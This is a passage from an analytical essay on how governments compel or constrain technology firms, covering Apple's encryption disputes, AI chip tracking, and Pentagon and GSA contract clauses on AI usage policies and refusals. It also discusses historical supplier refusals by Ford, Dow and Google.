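Prosecutors said that Apple met the same test because it had designed the phone and still controlled its software, it could easily spare a few engineers, and the FBI could not get into the phone without it. Apple answered that it had sold the phone and had no connection with the crime. It argued that the telephone company only had to lend something it already had, while Apple would have to create something it thought dangerous and then guard it. Apple also said that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment, and that Congress had deliberately left firms like Apple out of CALEA.

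Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn accepted much of this reasoning in another case 13 days after Pym's order. Investigators wanted to open the iPhone of Jun Feng, who had already pleaded guilty to a drug offence. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could extract the data without writing new software, and prosecutors said the company had helped in at least 70 earlier cases. Orenstein still refused the request. He held that courts could not use the All Writs Act to grant a power that Congress had considered and decided not to give. He also thought that Apple was too remote from Feng's crime, that the burden was unreasonable, and that the government had not proved it needed Apple's help. His ruling did not bind Pym or any other judge, but it was awkward for the government because Apple would have had to do less than in San Bernardino.

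Neither case reached an appeals court. On 21 March, the day before a hearing in California, the government told Pym that an outside party had shown it a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later it said the method had worked and dropped the case. In April someone gave investigators Feng's passcode, and the government withdrew its appeal in Brooklyn too. The government's claim that it needed Apple was weaker than it had seemed. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not consulted all its own technical specialists before it went to court, and that one unit knew of a supplier already close to a solution.

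The government dropped its case against Apple because it no longer needed the company's help. Whether a court could make a firm write software against its will was still unsettled when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic ten years later. National Law Review reads too much into the Apple case when it concludes that the case confirmed practical limits on the government's power to compel changes to a product.

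### The United Kingdom's notice to Apple

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the British home secretary an express power that the FBI lacked, which is to give a communications company a technical capability notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice obliges the company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, but does not authorise surveillance by itself. The company may have to be able to remove encryption that it has applied. It can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, but it must not reveal that the notice exists without the home secretary's permission.

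In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, which the *Washington Post* reported the following month. The dispute mainly concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple keeps the keys for ordinary iCloud accounts in its data centres. With the setting turned on, the keys for backups, photographs and notes stay on the user's own devices, but Apple still holds the keys for email, contacts and calendars. The notice covered users of the setting worldwide, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British research foundation. Computer Weekly later reported that a tribunal document, based on "assumed facts", indicated that the notice extended to all data stored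 on iCloud.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain before the end of February. FIPR describes the withdrawal as a refusal to do what the Home Office wanted, while Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, says Apple appears to have effectively complied. Apple probably did both. A British customer who cannot turn the setting on has an ordinary account, which Apple can open if it receives a warrant. But Apple kept offering the setting everywhere else, so if the notice really was worldwide, the Home Office got only a small part of what it had demanded.

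The Trump administration objected on behalf of American users. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Apple's first legal challenge was later dismissed because of a "change of circumstances". But the *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued another order in September, apparently limited to British users. The EFF, an American digital rights group, said that the narrower scope did not make the demand any better (EFF, 2025). The narrower order is less intrusive for people outside Britain, but that does not help British users, and Apple would still have to build and guard the means of access.

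Apple began a second challenge in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, although the government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports, so confirmation would tell hostile states and criminals little new. Keenan and Basri say that no British court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

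The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue that the act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. As of 21 November 2026, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Those who already had it would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had apparently set no deadline.

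Secrecy is harder to justify for a notice of this kind than for a wiretap. A suspect who learns about a wiretap will stop talking, so the police have a reason to hide it. But a notice that changes a product affects millions of people who are not suspects and who may be choosing where to keep their medical records or business plans. In a letter that the tribunal quotes, two members of Congress said that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Lawmakers therefore could not learn from Apple how the order might affect their constituents.

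### Blocked investigations and stolen access

The British government argues that online accounts should not be exempt from the rules that apply to everything else. In a statement quoted by Alexander Martin, a spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that the notice served on Apple only requires the company to maintain help it has given for years. The spokesperson said such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This argument has some merit, because Apple let each customer switch off its ability to answer a warrant, which had been an ordinary feature of its service, and no legislature voted on the change.

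Encryption has hampered some investigations. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee shot dead three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI needed more than four months to get into his two iPhones, where it found evidence of his contacts with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, said that agents had needed the information months earlier. In November 2016 the Manhattan district attorney reported that his office had lawfully seized 423 iPhones and iPads that it could not open.

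It is much less clear how often encryption stops a case. The FBI said repeatedly that it had failed to open 7,775 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 it admitted counting many of them more than once, and the *Washington Post* put the true figure at 1,000 to 2,000. Even an accurate count would not show how many cases failed, since investigators may have other evidence, as they did against Feng, whose guilty plea they got without opening his phone.

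The security objection is that access built for one government will not stay with that government, since thieves may steal it. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. The functions had come with the supplier's software, and the company had not asked for them. In November 2024, American agencies announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several US telephone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The following month, the government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which keeps the keys on users' devices.

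Other governments may demand the same access. Apple can tell an authoritarian government that it has no way to read an account, which is a better defence than saying it could read it but chooses not to. If Apple builds a way to do so for Britain, it can no longer say this about the affected accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* notes that a local company already runs iCloud in mainland China and stores customers' data there.

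In 2015 Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest, Matt Blaze and a dozen other specialists raised a technical objection to guaranteeing government access to encrypted messages. Many messaging systems delete each key soon after using it, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. A system that guarantees access to old messages has to keep those keys, or another key that can unlock them, where thieves might steal them. In 2018 two GCHQ officials proposed that messaging companies instead secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation as an extra member. Nobody would have to store keys, but the company would need the ability to hide a participant from any user, and someone who broke into its systems could use that ability too. The officials also argued, probably correctly, that some criminals would keep using a service even if they knew about the method.

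The Greek and American break-ins are strong evidence that wiretapping systems attract spies, but weaker evidence that no company can keep any kind of access safe. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts and the signing key for every iPhone, and no thief is publicly known to have taken either. But Apple controls those keys and uses them for its own purposes. A system that answers requests from many police forces in many countries would have more people and machines for an attacker to exploit.

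The police can instead break into individual devices, as the FBI did in San Bernardino and Pensacola. This is slow and expensive, and it depends on flaws that the manufacturer may fix or criminals may find first. It is also little help when investigators want data from thousands of accounts. But it lets them investigate particular suspects without making the manufacturer weaken everyone else's devices, so it seems the better choice for most serious cases.

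### Location checks and cut-offs in AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and American lawmakers want to stop smugglers from taking its best ones to China. They therefore care more about where a chip is than about what its owner does with it. In May 2025, a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check chips' locations. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* says the bill leaves room for further measures, including remote kill switches. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a proposal that would also have restricted chips from starting up.

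One kind of location check times a signal. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres by cable. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay the signal from a nearby chip.

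A check of this kind only produces information, whereas a remote cut-off would let someone disable the chip wherever it was, even if that person was mistaken or had stolen the command.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues against kill switches by comparing them with Clipper. It says that Clipper's built-in access gave adversaries a central weakness to exploit and reduced users' trust in their systems. A kill switch would likewise be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", in chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object publicly, because foreign customers might not buy a product they thought Washington could control, as with Clipper. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator had just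 demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

The comparison with Clipper works well for a cut-off, because anyone who obtained the command could shut off chips just as the government could. It is less convincing for a location check. A stolen location record would show where some chips were, which could be sensitive, but it would not reveal what people said, as Clipper would have, or stop a hospital scanner. The Chip Security Act also covers advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would leave much of the equipment on Nvidia's list unaffected.

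The bill has also become more flexible. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism. Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, points out that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled inspection. A signal-based check would be harder to evade this way but would require more from the product's design.

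Technical feasibility no longer seems to be the main obstacle to such a check. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

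In early December congressional leaders were preparing to add the bill to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The version Faisal describes would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, but not a remote cut-off.

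Nvidia had meanwhile begun to impose a form of tracking itself. According to Dylan Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company said on 30 November that firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal adds that the software can track chips for US government audits. In its post the previous year, Nvidia had defended monitoring tools that work with the user's knowledge and consent. These customers will know about the software, but they must accept it to keep buying from Nvidia.

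## Contract terms that limit government use

Nvidia can make foreign customers accept tracking software because it sells something they badly want. Companies can also attach conditions when they sell to governments. During the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions, critics of the restrictions often said that arms makers never tell the military how to use their products.

Contractors generally have no say in what the government targets with their products. A company that builds missiles to a military specification doesn't decide where they land, and DuPont had no say in how the Army used the plutonium from Hanford. But contractors restrict the government's use of their products in other ways. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that such restrictions happen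 "all the time". Arms makers impose them too, usually to protect their income.

### Technical data and the right to repair

An air force that buys a jet owns the aircraft, but it may not be free to use the drawings, repair manuals and software as it likes. Under American defence procurement rules, its rights depend mainly on who paid to develop each part.

| Who paid for development | What the government may do with the technical data |
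|---|---|
| The government | Use it for any purpose and give it to anyone |
| Both | Give it to other firms for government work, and usually to anyone after five years |
| The company | Use it internally, but not to manufacture the part, and not give it to another repair firm except in an emergency |

Suppose a helicopter maker spends $30 million of its own money developing a gearbox, and the Army buys the helicopters. The Army may fly them in any battle, but it cannot give the gearbox drawings to a machine shop that offers to make replacement gears for half the price. It could have shared the drawings if it had paid part of the development cost.

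The government gets wider rights over data for routine operation and maintenance, whoever paid for the development. But these rights do not cover detailed manufacturing data, and they are of little use if officials never ordered the documents. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The report found that a lack of data rights had limited how the Army and Air Force could maintain several systems, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 and C-130J transport aircraft.

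The F-35 fighter has the same problem on a larger scale. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the aircraft in 2001. It expected the company to maintain it throughout its life, and did not secure much of the technical data it would need to do that work itself. In 2023 the GAO reported that F-35s were fit to fly at least one of their missions only about 55% of the time. The causes included missing technical data, shortages of spare parts and slow repair depots. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, called the failure to obtain the data a serious mistake that had created a perpetual monopoly.

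Members of the armed forces have complained about such terms for years. In 2019 Elle Ekman, a Marine logistics officer, wrote in the *New York Times* that a contract required a maintenance unit in Japan to ship engines back to contractors in the United States, which took months. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, later said that when a small knob broke on a Black Hawk helicopter, the Army had to buy a new assembly for $47,000, although it could make the knob for $15. In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to seek a right to repair in its contracts. Both chambers of Congress put a version of this right into their defence bills that year, but negotiators removed it from the final text in December after contractors lobbied against it.

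The contractors' objection was reasonable, because a company that paid for a design can lose its advantage if the government gives the drawings to a rival, and it may then invest less or stop bidding. The government could also have bought the data at the start, while several firms were competing for the work. Programme managers who are short of money often put this off, and the price rises once only one supplier is left.

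Arms makers seldom forbid an operation, but their contract terms can affect how many aircraft are ready for it. Anthropic's terms were unusual mainly because they ruled out some lawful uses on ethical and safety grounds, which few traditional contractors have tried to do.

### Purchasing routes

How easily a company can restrict the government's use depends on how the government buys. Agencies buy most of their AI as a commercial product under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts. They get what the company already sells, on roughly the terms it offers other customers. The company's usage policy is therefore the starting point, as Tillipman explains. An agency that wants broader rights needs the company's agreement and may have to pay more.

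An agency can have even less room to negotiate when AI is added to a product it already uses. If the maker of its office software adds an AI assistant, the existing agreement usually covers the assistant too, and changing one sentence about AI could mean renegotiating the whole agreement. Agencies can also order from contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, has already negotiated, but they generally cannot override restrictions that GSA accepted.

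Officials have more freedom in a negotiated procurement under Part 15 of the same rulebook, which lets them write terms for the particular purchase. But a negotiated procurement takes longer and involves more paperwork, so agencies often avoid it when buying AI.

The Pentagon has often used "other transactions", flexible agreements for research, prototypes and some production that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. In July 2025 its AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through these agreements (CDAO, 2025). Other transactions have no standard terms on use, so any restrictions on the government, or broad rights for it, depend on what the two sides negotiate.

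The developer may not be the firm that deals with the government. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company. In an arrangement like this, the developer has one agreement with the platform company, which has another with the Pentagon. A restriction in the first agreement binds the Pentagon only if it is also included in the second.

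### The "any lawful use" memorandum

Hegseth tried to replace these varied starting points with a single rule. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, he gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

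The second instruction may go further than the first. A contract can cancel a company's written policy, but the model may still refuse a request because of its training, or a separate filter may block the answer. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks Hegseth's wording can reasonably cover refusals and filters as well as contract terms. That reading fits Hegseth's purpose, since an officer who is allowed to ask a question still needs the model to answer it.

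An "any lawful use" clause also lets the agency's own lawyers decide difficult cases first. The law on a new kind of surveillance, for example, may be unclear for years, and the agency can act on its lawyers' opinion long before any judge considers the question.

### OpenAI's terms and the later agreements

Anthropic refused to accept the clause without the two exceptions it wanted, and the government moved to exclude the company. Within hours, on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI said it had secured limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons while allowing the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes".

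The terms that OpenAI first published define the limits mostly through existing law and Pentagon policy. The surveillance limits refer to the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other authorities. The weapons limits refer to a Pentagon directive of January 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted exceptions that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful.

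OpenAI said its contract also fixed these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not give the Pentagon more freedom. The published terms support this for autonomous weapons, because they give the directive's date, but they do not show whether the surveillance laws are fixed in the same way.

The agreement caused a backlash among users and among employees of both OpenAI and Google. On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted new wording that barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Under the amendment, the ban included deliberate tracking with personal information bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

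OpenAI has another form of control because it runs the models on its own cloud and says it has "full discretion" over the filters that monitor their use. The published terms do not settle whether the Pentagon can have a filter removed if it blocks a lawful request. Tillipman notes the irony in Washington Technology that a company that accepted "any lawful use" might have more practical control than the one that refused it. Altman has said the filters may annoy the government, but he hopes it will put up with them because the models are good. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

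Contract documents released since then have answered only some of the questions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, which run operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. This does not show that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

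One of the documents called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer first told the outlet that this was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract omits it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. The document is still good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, even if OpenAI never agreed to the wording.

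On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for classified networks, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a July letter to the department. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists the suppliers as OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, a startup. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the deals the Pentagon made after its break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over use, but that it is unclear whether it has found an adequate replacement for Claude. If it has not, it has less bargaining power than one would expect of a buyer with seven suppliers.

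### The civilian clause

GSA drafted a similar rule, GSAR 552.239-7001, for the contracts it manages. The version it circulated in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing to produce answers or analysis because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

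Companies objected, and in June GSA published a narrower version. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. It kept the ban on policy-based refusals, but Letson, Fuentes and Delmare note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the government could not use the ban to require retraining or changes to a model's weights.

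Suppose a benefits office buys a chatbot to summarise claims. Under the March draft, the office could also have used it to investigate claimants for fraud, if the law allowed it. Under the June version, the office would need a contract that covered fraud investigations. But if some claims mentioned immigration status, the supplier could not make the chatbot refuse to summarise them just because company policy forbade handling such information.

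At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it change its contracts before it finishes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. GSA still has to complete the formal process, including another round of public comment, and has not said when it will.

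Where it applies, GSA's AI contract clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This weakens the usual rule that contracts start from a commercial seller's terms. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently values some of the restrictions that companies build into their products.

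The government is also setting terms for model output. Earlier drafts of the clause required suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles", based on an order by President Trump against ideological bias in AI. The final version mostly replaces these principles with a requirement to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the EFF, quoted by Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*, worries that officials could use this phrase to reject suppliers whose models produce content with views the officials dislike. In October, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on ideological neutrality in AI purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

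### Buying Americans' location records

The difference between a flat prohibition and a clause that restates the law is easiest to see where the law is unsettled. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of records for a million phones in the United States, with one position every 15 minutes. That comes to about 35 billion positions, far too many for analysts to read. An AI system could work out where each owner lives from the phone's location at night, then list which of them attended a particular protest.

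In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think this decision applied to records it could buy. The agency had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not. An agency lawyer could therefore advise that buying and searching such data is lawful, although a court might later disagree.

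Suppose the agency agrees in its contract with the AI company not to use the system to analyse Americans' location records in bulk, even if the law allows it. The agency breaks this promise as soon as it starts the analysis, and the company does not need to prove that buying the records was illegal. The two sides could still argue about the word "bulk". A million phones would clearly count, but 40 phones seen near a submarine base might not.

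The clause OpenAI first published ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this limit to existing legal authorities. Under such a clause, an agency has probably kept its promise if its lawyers are right about the law. If a court later decides that the agency needed a warrant, the company can argue that the agency broke the contract as well as the law. The contract claim is useful because a company generally cannot sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights.

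A contract clause that freezes the applicable law at the date of signing would not help much here. It would stop the agency from relying on looser rules adopted later, but the agency's argument already works under the current rules.

OpenAI's amended wording falls between these two clauses. If the agency used purchased records to follow a named activist, it would have great difficulty denying that the tracking was deliberate. It would have a better argument if it searched all million phones for patterns that suggested foreign spying and produced a list of Americans' homes along the way. It could call the list an incidental result, and so not "intentional" surveillance. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" may defeat the prohibition unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable results. The agency could also argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws"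 means the limit goes no further than the law does.

The remedies are weak under all three versions. In an ordinary federal contract, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute, and if it wins, months or years later, it normally gets money, which can be a small amount. Bitmanagement, a German company, sued for almost $600 million after the US Navy installed its software on hundreds of thousands of computers but paid for far fewer licences. It won, and the court awarded it $154,400. An AI company might struggle to show even that much loss from the location project, because the agency would have paid for the service and the harm would fall on the people in the records. Those people are not parties to the contract and generally could not enforce it.

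In an other transaction agreement, the parties can negotiate stronger remedies, such as a right to end the service immediately. But the company could use that right only after learning about the project, which is hard if the agency runs the model on a classified network that the company cannot see.

The main advantage of a flat prohibition is that a government lawyer who reads it before the project starts has to warn the agency that the planned analysis would break the contract. If the contract only restates the law, the lawyer can repeat the legal opinion the agency already has.

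### Israel's Nimbus contract

Governments can also use a contract to stop a supplier from enforcing its usage policy. In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to public bodies, including ministries and the military, under a contract called Nimbus worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported, based on leaked Israeli government documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting the state's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. According to the reports, they face financial penalties and legal action if they do. Israeli officials reportedly feared that employees, shareholders or campaigners would press the companies to withdraw.

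Google had earlier said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. Both accounts could be correct, because a policy can apply to a customer even if the supplier has given up the right to cut off service, although the supplier then has little way of enforcing it. Under Nimbus as reported, the companies would have to keep providing the service even if a ministry broke the policy. An "any lawful use" clause differs because it permits the use itself.

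The reports also described a term that applied if a foreign court made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it. The company was supposed to alert Israel by paying it a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country. An order from Italy, whose code is +39, would lead to a payment of 3,900 shekels. Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations.

A customer can have considerable bargaining power before it signs a contract. Google and Amazon were competing for Nimbus, a large contract, so Israel could demand this term from both. The term would have been much harder to obtain later, once ministries had moved their data and a supplier could threaten to leave.

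### Tillipman's case for legislation

Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract" and thinks it is a poor substitute for legislation. Lawmakers debate a statute in public, and it stays in force until they change it, whereas a contract binds only its signatories, who can rewrite it privately. Public criticism led OpenAI and the Pentagon to change their terms on domestic surveillance within days, and the public learned the new wording from Altman's social media post. Much of the final agreement is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well it protects them.

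She also argues that this approach serves the government badly. Fast commercial purchases make it harder for agencies to secure audit rights or avoid depending on one supplier, which is how the F-35's problems began. The Pentagon's guide to buying AI, which Trope describes, warned officials in August 2025 to secure the rights needed to maintain and upgrade a system. If the government punishes companies for bargaining hard, they may accept bad terms without pointing out the problems.

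A company can add a restriction to its contracts within weeks of discovering that its model has a new ability, whereas Congress may take years or, as with purchased location records, start to legislate and not finish. A supplier that waited for a statute would have to sell without limits in the meantime. Companies therefore have a good reason to negotiate terms now, but those terms are not an adequate replacement for a law. If OpenAI's contract stopped the agency from analysing its 35 billion positions, the agency could give the same records to another supplier's model, or to one that anyone can download, without breaching the contract. A law requiring a warrant for the records would apply whichever model the agency used.

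## Refusing to sell and withdrawing from government work

A company that dislikes a government's terms can decline the sale, or stop supplying when its contract ends. Whether this changes what the government can do depends mainly on how soon another supplier will sell it the same product or an adequate substitute.

### Ford's aircraft engines

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, the US Treasury began looking for an American firm to build the Merlin, the Rolls-Royce engine in Britain's Spitfire and Hurricane fighters. Chrysler examined one and said it would be quicker to design a new engine. Henry Ford had meanwhile offered to build 1,000 aircraft a day if the government let him do it his way. His son Edsel, the company's president, agreed to make 9,000 Merlins, 6,000 for Britain and 3,000 for the United States. He confirmed the agreement by telephone on 12 June, according to *This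 Day In History*.

Henry Ford, who still controlled the company, then overruled him. He was a committed isolationist, and TIME's *Business* reported that he would manufacture only for American defence. According to an Army telegram of 25 June, reproduced in McCutcheon's *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (2026), the American order alone was too small to start production, so refusing the British share ended the whole deal. Yet the company's British arm already had a contract to build the same engine for the British government, as the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Aero Engines* (1940) noted.

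The government found a substitute supplier almost at once. Max Gilman, the president of the Packard Motor Car Company, said on 24 June that he would take the job, and two days later a government adviser told Edsel Ford to hand Packard the drawings, the specifications and a sample engine. According to TIME, Gilman spoke of spending $30 million on retooling and hiring 14,000 workers, although his directors at first told reporters that "many matters require further study". Packard signed with Britain on 3 September. It ran its first two Merlins on test stands in August 1941 and reached full production in 1942. *Packard V-1650 Merlin*, published by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, gives the company's total output as 54,714 engines.

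Ten weeks passed between the collapse of the Ford deal and Packard's contract, but Ford's refusal probably caused only part of that delay. The day before the deal collapsed, the Army colonel handling it complained that neither side knew exactly what engine it was discussing. Ford wanted the government to pay about $23 million for tools, based on estimates the colonel called "pure guesses", and would promise only to build the engine according to the drawings. These disputes would have taken time to settle even if Henry Ford had approved the British order.

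### Dow and napalm

Many people wanted Dow Chemical to refuse to supply napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns. In 1965 the Air Force sought suppliers for a new form that was half polystyrene, a plastic made by Dow and 16 other American firms. According to the historian Robert Neer, writing for HistoryNet, the largest order, worth $11 million, went to United Technology Center in California. Dow and Witco Chemical received contracts of up to $5 million each.

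Dow became the main target of protest as the war in Vietnam grew. Students obstructed its campus recruiters, and other opponents boycotted its products. In a 1967 statement, the company's president, Herbert Doan, said napalm had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than half of one per cent of sales. He said Dow made it because the company should supply what soldiers need in wartime when it can.

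Critics had compared Dow to the German industrialists who told the Nuremberg trials that they were only following orders. Doan answered that the American government was still responsive to its people, and that Dow had made its own moral judgement to support the government's long-range goals. He said Dow would stop supporting the government if despots took over, and would stand judgement if history proved it wrong. Dow's board reconsidered the contract and decided to continue, though some directors dissented, according to International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'*.

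In one of the letters Doan quoted, a soldier wrote that the war would not end if companies like Dow suddenly refused to make napalm. This was probably true. Dow was the only producer by 1967, so an abrupt halt might have interrupted supplies, but its mixing line employed just ten people and other firms could make the main ingredient. The soldier's point also weakens Doan's argument, however. If another firm could easily replace Dow, the troops did not depend on Dow for napalm, and the company could have given notice and left without putting them at risk.

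Dow eventually stopped making napalm, without announcing a refusal. Its contract expired in May 1969, and TIME's *Corporations* reported months later that students were still locking up a Dow recruiter over napalm, which the company no longer made. Other producers replaced Dow, according to *Napalm*, Times Higher Education's review of Neer's book on the weapon.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software that flagged objects in the footage for a person to review, as SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018) describes. Most of Google's employees learned of the work only around the time the news site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said the software handled unclassified data and called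 the work "non-offensive". Many employees thought that distinction meant little, because the same software could help the military choose whom to strike.

Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures by early April, according to The Washington Times (2018), and nearly 5,000 by June, according to Jacobin (2018). That was roughly 6% of the 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company. The usual count is that about a dozen employees resigned, though Jacobin puts the number in the dozens.

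Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, first tried to calm the dispute by telling staff in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more such work until it had them (Fortune, 2018). On 1 June she told them that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The employees had unusual influence because Google was competing with other firms for a small number of AI researchers and could replace a lost contract more easily than lost researchers.

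Google published its principles on 7 June. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, for other technologies made mainly to injure people, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This was less than the letter had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The principles might not have forbidden even Maven, since software that flags vehicles in a video is arguably not a weapon. But the company did take them seriously for a while, and in October 2018 it cited them as one reason for not bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

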